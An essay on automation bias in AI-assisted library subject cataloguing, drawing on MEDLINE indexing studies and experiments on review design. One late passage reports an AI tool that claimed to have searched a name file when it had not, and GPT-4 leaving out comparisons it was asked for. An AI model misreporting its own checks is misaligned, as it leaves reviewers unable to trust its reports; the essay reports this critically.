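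Australian coders must analyse the entire clinical record before they assign a code, according to the *Clarification on the use of the Standards for ethical conduct* (2022) from IHACPA, the national pricing authority for health and aged care. A cataloguer can't read every book in full, but can apply the same principle by reading the contents page and introduction.

The most detailed recent advice for libraries is the American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which the association's Council adopted in June 2026. It allows AI to suggest terms, but staff with relevant expertise should keep final authority over them, especially for subject headings. It also advises libraries to specify who reviews the output, what training and subject knowledge reviewers need, and what power they have to reject it. The guidance doesn't require a person to check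 every heading, because it allows sampling where appropriate. A library that checks only a sample should still avoid implying that someone judged the rest.

This advice may change. Council passed it by 114 votes to none, with three abstentions, but told a committee to revisit it in light of concerns raised at the meeting and report back by winter 2027, according to the *July 2026 ALA Liaison Report* (2026).

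The general codes of ethics of the ALA and of IFLA, the international federation of library associations, are broader. Both say that librarians should organise material so that people can find it and maintain their professional skills. *IFLA AI Entry Point for Libraries and AI* (Cox and De Brasdefer, 2025) treats openness and accountability as values that should guide the use of AI. It is meant to help librarians think through their decisions and has no rule for approving a heading.

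Together, the codes support holding the reviewer responsible for an accepted suggestion, but they differ on what the reviewer must do before accepting it. Coders need evidence in the patient's record, while the library documents leave the amount of checking to the cataloguer or the employer. None sets a minimum time for a check.

### How a missing heading hides research

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from MEDLINE. People who prepare systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question, often want only studies of humans. Many use a filter that removes articles that have an animal heading but not the heading "Humans". If a study of people is indexed that way, the searcher never sees it.

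Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2025), in *Filtering failure*, measured how often this happens. They searched for trials published in 2021 and 2022, took the records the filter had removed, and screened them for studies of humans. MEDLINE marks whether software or a person did the indexing, so they could compare the methods.

| Indexing method | Records removed by the filter | Human studies among them | Clinical randomised trials in humans |
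|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully automated | 4,865 | 205 (4.2%) | 67 (1.38%) |
| Automated, then reviewed by a person | 3,062 | 69 (2.3%) | 7 (0.23%) |
| Done by a person | 2,517 | 56 (2.2%) | 5 (0.20%) |

The indexing errors in the top row show what a searcher can lose when a heading is missing, whatever the cause. They aren't cases of automation bias, because the indexing was fully automated and nobody approved the headings.

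Records that a person had reviewed were almost as good as those indexed by hand, which is encouraging. But the National Library of Medicine didn't choose articles for review at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages are also shares of the records that the filter removed, so they don't show what proportion of all relevant trials a searcher would miss.

The software often seemed to index articles by what they mentioned rather than what they were about. Askin and colleagues found human studies that it had indexed under animals, probably because the abstracts mentioned earlier animal research or the studies involved animal products such as meat or milk. A person who read the abstract would be unlikely to make either mistake, but a person who only glanced at a list of plausible headings might not notice that "Humans" was missing.

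A wider check found that omissions were the main problem. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*, assessed 711 records that software had indexed in early 2023. For each article, they listed the main concepts before looking at the headings. They judged 47% of the records deficient. In 43%, an important concept had no heading, while in about 10% a heading was too general. For example, an article on teaching people about chronic hives by video had no heading for education. The study had no human-indexed records for comparison, so we can't tell how many of these gaps a human indexer would have left.

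The Library replaced this software in April 2024. Askin, Ostapyk and Epp (2026, *Still a filtering failure?*) repeated their test on the new version and found that 25 of the 2,285 removed records (1.1%) were human studies, half the rate they had found for human indexers.

The older errors remain a problem because a library can replace a poor tool much faster than it can correct the records it produced. Some records were still uncorrected years after publication. Hundreds of reviews that used the filter were published while the earlier software was in use, and nobody knows whether the missing studies would have changed their conclusions.

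### When it is right to defer to a tool

If software omits the heading "Humans" half as often as people do, an indexer should have a better reason than professional pride for overruling it on that heading. A reviewer who makes a record worse by insisting on their own answer fails the searcher as much as one who accepts a bad suggestion.

The result doesn't justify deferring to the software on everything, because the comparison involved articles from different years and only one kind of error. Askin and colleagues also note that the new software does less well with headings that human indexers used inconsistently, because it was trained on their work. A tool trained on LCSH headings could well have the same weakness.

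It is tempting to decide the matter by asking whether the tool or the reviewer is more accurate overall, but a reviewer can improve on a tool that is better than they are. What matters is the effect of their changes:

right headings after review = right suggestions + errors corrected − right suggestions spoiled

Suppose a tool gets 90 headings out of 100 right, and a cataloguer working alone would get 80. If the cataloguer changes only eight suggestions that the book seems to contradict, and corrects six errors but spoils two right headings, the result is 94. If they correct two errors and spoil six right headings, the result is 86. Dell'Acqua's recruiters also lowered accuracy with their changes. A library that wants its staff to defer to the tool on a certain kind of heading should therefore find out whether their changes to those headings improve accuracy.

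The National Library of Medicine seems to use a rule of deference like this. According to a mailing-list message that Askin and colleagues quote, its human curators "leave terms in place unless they are sure they are wrong". With an accurate tool, this should prevent many needless changes. But the rule doesn't address omissions, which were by far the most common fault that Amar-Zifkin and colleagues found, and curators generally don't add missing headings outside a narrow set.

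A professional who approves a record without checking it can't honestly claim to have checked it, even if trusting the AI's suggestion was justified. Marking automatically indexed records, as MEDLINE does, is one way to avoid that claim, though the labels help only people who see them.

### Being able to give reasons

On a stricter view, reviewers should approve only the headings they can defend by pointing to something in the work. The cataloguer of *Possessed Landscapes* could do this for "Indigenous peoples--Land tenure--Burma" but not for "Self-determination, National", because Cole's introduction contradicted that heading.

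This standard fits cataloguing well because it allows a book to have more than one right set of headings. A reviewer can accept a defensible alternative to their first choice. They don't need to write down their reason, and for a simple book, a glance at the contents page may be enough to find one.

A cataloguer can also give "the tool is usually right" as a reason for approving a suggestion. That may be good enough for a transcribed title, but it is a weak reason for a subject heading because it would apply equally well to every heading the tool produces.

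An experienced cataloguer may recognise that a heading fits without being able to explain why. Requiring an explanation could then slow down the best reviewers and favour people who are good at making up justifications. This is a fair objection to requiring long written statements, but a weaker one to asking where in the book the subject appears, which experienced cataloguers should be able to answer if they have looked at the book. Experiments also suggest that people check more carefully when they expect to be held accountable for their accuracy, but neither the question nor accountability helps a reviewer who has no time to open the book.

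### Who is responsible when there is no time to check

Suppose a manager asks a cataloguer to finish 60 records in an eight-hour day, each with five suggested headings. Checking all 300 headings would take 20 hours at 4 minutes each. Even if the cataloguer did nothing else, they could check only 120, so the manager has in effect decided that at least 60% of the headings will go unchecked.

If an AI-suggested heading later causes trouble, the record will show that the cataloguer approved it. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

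In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 policies and concludes that people often cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Requiring a human reviewer can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable without making it safer. Green argues that agencies should show that their proposed form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Before promising that a person checks its records, a library could test whether its reviewers catch poor headings in the time they have.

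Even a useful tool may save little time. Frenzel (2025), in *Smart enough to mislead*, writes from experience at the London School of Economics that thoroughly checking and correcting a record takes at least as long as creating one. This is one metadata analyst's judgement and may not hold for simple books, but a manager who assumes large savings without measuring the checking time puts the approver's reputation at risk.

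The codes give reviewers some support. The Cataloging Ethics Steering Committee calls for a fair work environment and acknowledges that cataloguers need institutional support to bring about systemic change. AHIMA's standards for coding professionals also cover managers, so a manager who encourages careless coding is breaking them too. The American Library Association treats a lack of staff capacity as a legitimate reason to delay or refuse an AI tool. In June, the American Library Association (2026) announced a library workers' bill of rights that calls for fairness and access to representation in disciplinary cases, although it depends on libraries choosing to endorse it.

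Hospitals have publicly accepted that they share responsibility for coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) rejects claims that AI has raised health care costs by changing how hospitals code patients' care, and points to hospitals' legal, ethical and contractual obligations to ensure appropriate coding. The association is defending its members, but its argument works only if those obligations belong to the hospital as well as to the coder.

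None of this removes the reviewer's responsibility. It is hard to blame the employer alone for mistakes like the "persistence" label in the medical-notes experiment, which one click could have prevented. It is probably fairest to hold the employer responsible for whether a proper check is possible, and the reviewer for how they use the time and information they have.

A reviewer who can't do the checks should tell the manager, as AHIMA expects coders to do when they find improper practices. If nothing changes, the reviewer should at least not describe the headings as checked. People with insecure jobs may find even this difficult, which is a reason to blame them less, but other libraries would still be wrong to trust the record.

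### Is proofreading a machine a worse job?

*To Err Is Human, to Detect Errors Is Human-in-the-Loop*, a cataloguer's essay, objects to the reviewer's role itself, so more time for review would not resolve its complaint. The machine would do the subject analysis, and the cataloguer would approve the result or ask for another attempt, like a spell checker for software. Some researchers reassure cataloguers that they will still be needed as reviewers, but the essay argues that this ignores how dreary the work would be. It also warns that a library needs few such reviewers, so many cataloguers would lose their jobs.

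The essay includes no survey or experiment showing how many cataloguers share this view. At least one of the MEDLINE indexers in 2002 had a similar complaint, but other people may prefer revising to starting from scratch. The objection is stronger as an argument about the quality of the judgement. The American Library Association warns that automation moves most decisions to the end of a task, which it considers especially harmful when cataloguers choose subject terms. A person who begins with the book decides what matters in it before thinking about headings, but may never make that decision if the headings come first.

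Reviewing AI suggestions can also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Frenzel's colleagues found generative AI useful for assigning economics subject codes, but felt that they became less able to assign codes without it and less familiar with the scheme. These were impressions rather than test results, but an employer that wants competent reviewers in ten years still has to give them some records to classify from scratch.

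*Artificial intelligence as an instrument for smarter cataloguing*, a dialogue between two cataloguing experts, takes the opposite view. They hope that technology will free people from repetitive tasks for more valuable work, as earlier automation did in libraries. Both sides could be right about different tasks. Few cataloguers would miss typing publication details, but working out what a difficult book is about is some of the most valuable work they do. If a tool takes over that work and leaves them to proofread, they are left with the worse part of the job.

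Managers can reply that the alternative is often no headings at all. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues report that MEDLINE added 1,279,327 indexed citations in 2023, 74% more than in 2013. They cite estimates that human indexing cost about $10 per article and took two to three months. Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues (2026), in *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025*, found that backlogs and shrinking resources were among the main reasons for automating. While an article waits for an indexer, nobody can find it by subject heading, and that delay harms searchers too.

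This is a strong argument for using software, and an imperfect heading today may well be more useful than a good one in three months, but it is a much weaker argument for having a person approve headings they haven't had time to judge. A library with a large backlog could publish the software's headings, clearly labelled as software-generated, and have people review only the records where an error would do most harm. Giustini and colleagues report that MEDLINE now works roughly like this, with people reviewing about a third of records, chosen partly from high-impact subjects and frequently searched topics.

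### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act treats automation bias as a matter for designers and employers as well as reviewers. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on their output. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

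Ordinary subject cataloguing almost certainly falls outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, but not describing books. Software that ranks job applicants, like the kind the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study thought they were using, would normally be covered.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An organisation that uses a listed system should check the current version of the Act for its deadline.

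## When and how to show the suggestion

Cataloguing software can show suggestions as soon as a record opens, after the cataloguer has chosen their own headings, or only as comments on a finished record. It can also make a suggested heading easier or harder to reject, and add scores or explanations. Nobody appears to have compared these designs with subject cataloguers, so most of the evidence comes from medicine and from people doing unfamiliar tasks online.

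### Which judgement comes first

Most tools show the suggestion first, which is probably quickest when the suggestions are good. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared this with asking for the expert's own judgement first. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers, and could then revise it.

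| | AI's answers first | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (less disputed findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (less disputed findings) | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 189 seconds | 191 seconds |
| Images for which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Radiologists who saw the AI's answers first agreed with it more often, whether it was right or wrong. The differences in accuracy are small and, with so few radiologists, could be due to chance. Across all findings, the two groups were 91% and 90% accurate, and the AI alone was 94% accurate.

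The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. They also felt that the AI slowed them down, although both groups took about the same time. Asking for a judgement first may therefore protect people from bad advice partly by making them ignore all advice, including good advice.

Physicians in a newer trial were more willing to revise their answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 US physicians difficult written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who answered alone first scored 75%, which rose to 82% after they consulted the AI. Those who used it from the start scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance, but the physicians who used the AI from the start did significantly better on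 the final diagnosis and next steps.

The model scored 87% without a physician, so this trial mostly shows what happens when the advice is good. Even then, the AI's second opinion lowered the score for the diagnosis and next steps in 12 cases and raised it in 52. Showing the suggestion first would be riskier with a cataloguing tool that is wrong about half the time.

Judging before seeing the suggestion probably doesn't remove anchoring completely. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 312 people estimated quantities and saw a misleading number either before or after the relevant information. On average, their estimates were 51% of the way from the misleading number to the true value if they saw the number first, and 68% if they saw it last. The experiment used ordinary anchors rather than AI advice, and the people who saw the number last did not record an answer before seeing it.

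Order can also affect public trust. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* reports that people who read about imaginary medical consultations disliked the use of AI in diagnosis unless the doctor made an independent assessment first. Library users might feel the same way about catalogue records, though they have much less at stake.

### Comments on a finished record

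A tool can also wait for the cataloguer to finish and then point out possible mistakes. The largest test of this approach took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a program called AI Consult. The program read what the clinician had typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians could ignore a yellow signal, but had to open and acknowledge a red one.

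Independent physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the records of clinicians who had the program. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. Staff from Penda, which runs the clinics, and OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study. The study is still some of the best evidence for this arrangement, because the clinicians were treating real patients.

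The share of visits in which the program's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned from its comments. Cataloguers who build their own headings before receiving comments would keep practising, which they might not do if they started from a list.

Penda's program at first commented only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then, the clinician had often already explained the plan and was uncomfortable changing it, so Penda moved the comments to the moment when the clinician finished each part of the record. In a library, comments should arrive before the cataloguer releases the record. In LC Labs' outline for the Library of Congress, for example, cataloguers review a record before marking it complete and ready for OCLC.

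People may stop reading comments if there are too many. In early tests, the program gave so many red alerts for details missing from patients' histories that Penda relaxed the threshold. A cataloguing tool that objected to every defensible alternative would have the same problem.

The AI may also anchor on the person's answers. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. In the samples of output they compared, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's own list in 48% of cases when it had received the physician's answers, and in 3% when it had not. A tool that reads the cataloguer's headings first may likewise approve them too easily. The software should generate its own headings from the book and save them before comparing them with the record.

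Feedback may also give people fewer new ideas than direct suggestions do. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared an AI that gave direct suggestions with one that gave feedback on people's own reasoning. Feedback generally made people more reflective and led to better outcomes, while direct suggestions took less effort and seemed to inspire new directions.

### One book in three orders

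Suppose a library receives a history of Hungarian television. A third of the book is about advertising and a quarter is about how the government used television, but the book mentions Soviet programmes only in passing. The tool suggests "Television broadcasting--Hungary--History", "Television and politics--Hungary" and "Television broadcasting--Soviet Union", but no heading for advertising. The cataloguer, working alone, would notice advertising but overlook politics.

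If the suggestions come first, the cataloguer sees two good headings and a third that looks plausible beside them, and may accept all three. Three is a normal number of headings for a book, so the cataloguer may not look for a fourth and could miss the one for advertising.

If the cataloguer goes first, they read the contents page and enter headings for the history of broadcasting and for television advertising. When they then see the suggestions, they check the contents page again and add a heading for politics. They reject the Soviet heading because they have seen how little the book covers that subject. But if they are as reluctant to revise their first answer as the veterinary radiologists were, they will not add the politics heading.

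If the tool only comments, the cataloguer finishes the record with the same two headings. A useful comment would be that chapters 4 to 6 are about government control and no heading covers them. The tool would have no reason to mention Soviet television. The record will still lack a politics heading if the tool approves the cataloguer's headings too readily, or if the cataloguer has learned to dismiss its comments.

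For subject headings, I would be cautious about any order that lets the reviewer skip their own analysis.

 

A less demanding way to have cataloguers judge first is to ask them for one sentence on what the book is about before showing the suggestions. The tool can still save time on finding and building headings. Ziadeh and Knoche note that many of the systems they reviewed automated a whole analysis and left people only to agree or disagree, although older design advice is to work out which steps need automating. In cataloguing, finding and building headings is a better candidate for automation than deciding what the book is about. This approach would fail if cataloguers pasted in the publisher's summary, especially if the tool had used the same summary.

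For titles and authors, which software transcribes well, showing the suggestion first is usually reasonable.

### List or pre-filled, long or short

An advisory list is the safer default for subject headings, because people with pre-filled labels missed more of the harder terms in Levy and colleagues' study of medical notes. Accepting each good heading from a list takes a little more effort, and a list can fail in the same way as pre-filling if the software has a button that accepts every suggestion at once.

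A longer list misses fewer subjects but takes longer to check. The indexers in the 2002 trial had to pass over about 19 headings per article. OCLC's Connexion shows at most five. Library of Congress cataloguers usually assign fewer than that, so a list of five can look like a complete record. A library could show a few headings and offer more on request, though no experiment described here establishes the best number.

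Rejecting a heading should take as little effort as accepting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of making rejection take more effort. They showed 2,784 online workers figures for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by AI from company reports, and asked whether each was correct. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong to reject it, while the others also had to type the right one.

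Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. They also changed fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall: it was 68%, against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared when Beck and colleagues allowed for other factors. Requiring extra effort can therefore discourage bad corrections as well as good ones. In a catalogue, the net effect would depend on how often the tool is right and how much harm each kind of error does.

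The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of the errors involving a mistyped or invented number, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. A convenient "reject" button won't help a cataloguer who doesn't know that a subdivision breaks the rules.

Software can make headings easier to correct as well as to reject. The Library of Congress interview *Could Artificial Intelligence Help Catalog Thousands of Digital Library Books?* describes an early prototype that showed cataloguers broader, narrower and related terms with each suggestion. If it suggested "Butterflies" for a book on how butterflies are named, the cataloguer could look through those terms for a better one without starting a new search. Cataloguers should also be able to reject a heading immediately and replace it later, as long as the software keeps the record open until they do.

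### Confidence scores

Cataloguers at the Library of Congress asked for information about the software's confidence, and LC Labs added confidence levels to a later prototype. A confidence score can help reviewers decide where to look first, but only if it matches the software's real accuracy. If the software gives 100 headings a score of 80%, about 80 should be right. A library can test this on its own books by having cataloguers judge a sample of headings at each confidence level.

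Colours and symbols can have more influence than the score behind them. The X-ray software showed a red triangle beside any finding it scored 0.60 or above. Among radiologists who saw the AI's answers first, 48% reported findings with scores from 0.60 to 0.65, but only 20% reported those from 0.55 to 0.59. Among those who made their own judgement first, the figures were 40% and 25%. A statistical analysis by Fogliato and colleagues also found a much larger jump at the threshold in the group that saw the AI's answers first.

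A cataloguing tool that showed headings scored above 80% in green and lower-scoring ones in amber could have a similar effect, leading reviewers to treat scores of 79% and 81% as very different. It would be better to show the score in plain text and make clear whether it measures how well the heading fits the book or only whether the heading exists.

### Explanations, links and similar works

An explanation helps when it makes a suggestion easier to check. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people caught more errors when they could see the AI's route go through a wall. For the Hungarian book, the explanation "Chapters 7 to 10 are about television advertising" lets the cataloguer go straight to the evidence. "Advertising is an important theme in this insightful study" sounds convincing but doesn't make checking faster.

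If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, an explanation that cuts each check from 4 minutes to 1 reduces the time spent per error found from 80 minutes to 20, provided the quicker check is just as reliable.

Explanations that don't help people check a suggestion can do harm. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites work by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. A cataloguer who reads a fluent paragraph about a book may feel they have examined the book itself.

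A link to the supporting passage is usually more useful than a paragraph of reasoning, but it can mislead. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that clickable sources influence how much people trust AI, so a link could make a heading more persuasive even if nobody opens it. The passage may also show that the book mentions a topic without showing that it is a main subject. A tool could find dozens of passages about the Salween Peace Park in *Possessed Landscapes*, although the park is only the setting for the book's argument. Links to the contents page, with the number of pages on each topic, would be more help in judging whether a topic is a main subject.

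Links for the suggested headings cannot show cataloguers a subject that the tool missed. To help them notice one, the software could display the whole contents page and mark the chapters that no suggested heading covers.

Cataloguers at the Library of Congress also hoped that seeing similar works would help them review suggestions. Similar records can show which form of heading will keep related books together, but not what the new book is about. The Library's cataloguers already choose headings before they search for similar works, and software could follow the same order by showing similar works only after the cataloguer has chosen headings.

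Researchers have also tried showing people reasons why a suggestion might be wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that this reduced overreliance more than ordinary supporting explanations. But Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results for showing evidence against a recommendation. In some studies, people spent more time considering the recommendation, but in another, the evidence only increased their mental workload. A specific warning, such as "the book mentions Soviet television on only two pages", is probably worth including because the cataloguer can check it quickly.

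### Evidence without a recommendation

Some designers would have the AI present evidence without a recommendation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this evaluative AI. The system shows what supports and contradicts each possibility, and the person decides. A cataloguing tool might list the passages for and against treating politics as a main subject of the Hungarian book, without proposing a heading.

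In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people received its recommendation, while others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without one. Accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who received a recommendation accepted themes on weaker evidence. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as people who had no AI.

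Benk and Miller measured this standard with a formula from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right from wrong from how readily they say yes:

c = −0.5 × [Z(share of right answers accepted) + Z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

Z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and a lower c means that the person needs less evidence to accept a suggestion. Suppose one cataloguer accepts 80% of the headings that fit and 20% of those that don't, which gives a c of 0. Another accepts 90% and 34%, which gives a c of about −0.43. If half of the suggestions fit, the first cataloguer is right 80% of the time and the second 78%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would see little difference, although the second cataloguer lets in 70% more poor headings.

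People who knew more about the puzzles were better at solving them, but their standard of evidence was no stricter. They were not professionals, however, so we can infer little from this about experienced cataloguers.

The main drawback of showing only the evidence is that people take longer, an average of 48.5 seconds compared with 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. People may also too easily interpret the evidence to fit their first impression. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of urgent medical decisions, an AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve diagnosis, but participants made better decisions when the AI added a recommendation. The researchers suggest that a conflicting recommendation may challenge people in a way that a summary doesn't.

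For most books, then, a library would have little reason to remove recommendations altogether. Showing evidence without a recommendation is more promising for difficult books, where the cataloguer has to do the analysis anyway.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to press a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first.

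When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, workers who were shown its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. Workers in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. Workers without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing removed only part of the harm. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

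Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without it. Because a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that when the AI was right, workers did slightly worse with forcing (roughly 67%) than without it (roughly 72%). They seem to have rejected some correct suggestions as well as incorrect ones.

They also rated the system as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 against 2.64. They liked and trusted it slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A library that chooses the design its staff prefer could therefore pick one that makes errors harder to catch.

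Buçinca and colleagues found that on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work. But when the advice was wrong, other people improved almost as much at identifying the right ingredient. Their success rate rose from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for those who enjoy such work.

Later results are mixed. The trial with veterinary radiologists and Everett and colleagues' trial with physicians both tested one of the three designs, in which people give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Neither found a clear gain in overall accuracy over seeing the AI's answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs did especially little for people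 who were less inclined to effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing may have made automation bias worse. None of these studies exactly repeated the 2021 experiment, so it isn't clear whether the tasks, the people or the designs account for the differences.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends extra clicks and disclaimers at important decisions. OCLC's Record Manager requires cataloguers to press a button to see suggestions, much like one design in the meal experiment. A person who presses the same button 60 times a day will probably stop thinking about it. A 30-second wait on each of 60 records would take half an hour, and the cataloguer might spend it checking email. Writing a sentence about the book is harder to do without thinking, and a library can reserve it for records where an error would do the most harm.

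### How the AI should express doubt

A language model can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But...*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and answered more accurately themselves. People also seem to have relied less on wrong AI answers, though they still relied on some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

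A warning is much more helpful to a cataloguer when it gives a specific reason for doubt, such as "The summary doesn't name a country, so the place may be wrong." A general warning is of limited use because the cataloguer can't tell from it what to check. If the same warning appeared on every heading, reviewers would probably ignore it, just as Penda's clinicians might have ignored red alerts if there had been too many.

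The tool should sometimes make no suggestion. Suppose it generates 10 headings for a batch of books that should have 8, and 6 of the 10 are right. If it withholds the four with the lowest confidence, and three of those are wrong, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.83 while recall falls from 0.75 to 0.63. The reviewer then has fewer wrong headings to catch but more missing ones to find. Reviewers can also take an empty space to mean that no heading is needed, so the screen should show where the tool withheld a heading for lack of evidence.

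The screen should also show what the tool read. For example, a line such as "Book text not used" beside OCLC's suggestions would remind the cataloguer of their limits. If a model received only the first 30,000 characters of a book, the screen should show where the text stopped.

AI developers ask for similar behaviour in their guidelines for how models should act. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks answers from best to worst as confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. On that ranking, a model should leave a heading out rather than suggest a wrong one with a warning. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks them to acknowledge uncertainty and be honest about what they did and did not do. The tool in the Bukowski case claimed to have searched the name file when it hadn't, which a model that followed the constitution would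 not do.

These documents describe how developers want models to behave, and models don't always behave that way. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to work independently, but the physicians' answers still influenced it, and in about 10% of the cases where it gave a second opinion, it left out the comparison the researchers had asked for. A library shouldn't rely on a model's own account of its checks. The software can log each search and display "found in the name file" only when the log contains a successful search, with a link to the record.

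## How to organise review and audit its results

A library that receives more suggestions than its staff can check thoroughly has to choose between checking all of them quickly and checking only some of them thoroughly. In both cases, it also needs to find out whether its reviewers catch poor headings.

### Which records should a person review?

Suppose 1,000 records with suggested headings arrive each month, and 100 of them contain a poor heading. A proper check takes 20 minutes and, to keep the example simple, always finds the problem.

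| What staff check | Hours needed | Poor records found | Poor records left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every record | 333 | 100 | 0 |
| The 300 records that seem riskiest | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 300 records chosen at random | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 100 records chosen at random | 33 | 10 | 90 |

If staff have only 100 hours, they could check all 1,000 records for 6 minutes each, but nobody knows how many of the poor ones they would find. Spending those hours on the 300 riskiest records works better than spending them on 300 chosen at random, if the library can predict where the errors are. The figure of 60 assumes that the library can predict this fairly well.

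A random sample finds few errors but shows how common they are. If staff check 100 random records and find 10 poor ones, the month's error rate is probably between 6% and 17%. Checking only the risky records can't give this estimate because they aren't typical. A library that concentrates on them should also sample the rest, or it won't learn about the 40 poor records it didn't check.

Full review makes most sense for a new tool, when the library doesn't yet know where the tool makes errors. But full review doesn't guarantee records as good as those people make alone. In blind ratings at the Finnish workshop in 2019, subject terms that people chose with the software's help scored slightly below those chosen without it (Schumann and Mergel, 2026, *AI-Supported Automated Subject Indexing and Metadata Management with Annif and Finto AI*).

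Reviewing only the suggestions in which the software has low confidence can catch doubtful headings, but a heading that the software never suggested has no confidence score for the reviewer to see. *Automation of content indexing with machine learning methods and Annif* (Rajendram Bashyam and Kasprzik, 2026) reports that the software at the ZBW, a German economics library, missed 84% of the headings it should have assigned among those with ten or fewer training examples, and 40% among the most common headings. The software often found one aspect of a work, such as its economics, and missed another, such as the place. A library with a similar tool should also have people review records on rare subjects and records whose headings cover only one aspect of the title.

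The harm an error would do matters as well as its likelihood. A rough way to rank records is:

priority = chance of a poor heading × harm if it stays ÷ minutes needed to check

Suppose a local pamphlet has a 30% chance of a poor heading, which would do 20 minutes' worth of harm, and its record takes 20 minutes to check. Its priority is 0.3 × 20 / 20 = 0.3. A textbook whose record hundreds of libraries will copy has only a 5% chance of a poor heading, but the error would do 400 minutes' worth of harm. If its record also takes 20 minutes to check, its priority is 0.05 × 400 / 20 = 1, so it should be checked first. The estimates of harm will be crude, but making them at least forces the library to say which records matter most.

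### How the National Library of Medicine automated its indexing

The US National Library of Medicine moved from full to selective review over about 20 years. Its indexers began using MTI's suggestions in 2002. In 2011 the software began indexing 14 journals first, with people reviewing the results afterwards, and by 2015 it did this for 51, according to Giustini and colleagues. The library's *MEDLINE 2022 Initiative* (2021) then announced a move to automated indexing, which covered every MEDLINE journal from April 2022.

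The National Library of Medicine (2024) told users at an online question session that automation had cleared a backlog that peaked at more than 850,000 articles and had cut indexing time to a day. But the 2022 version of the software also often left the heading "Humans" off clinical trials. MTIX, which replaced it in 2024, is a neural network trained on millions of previously indexed articles.

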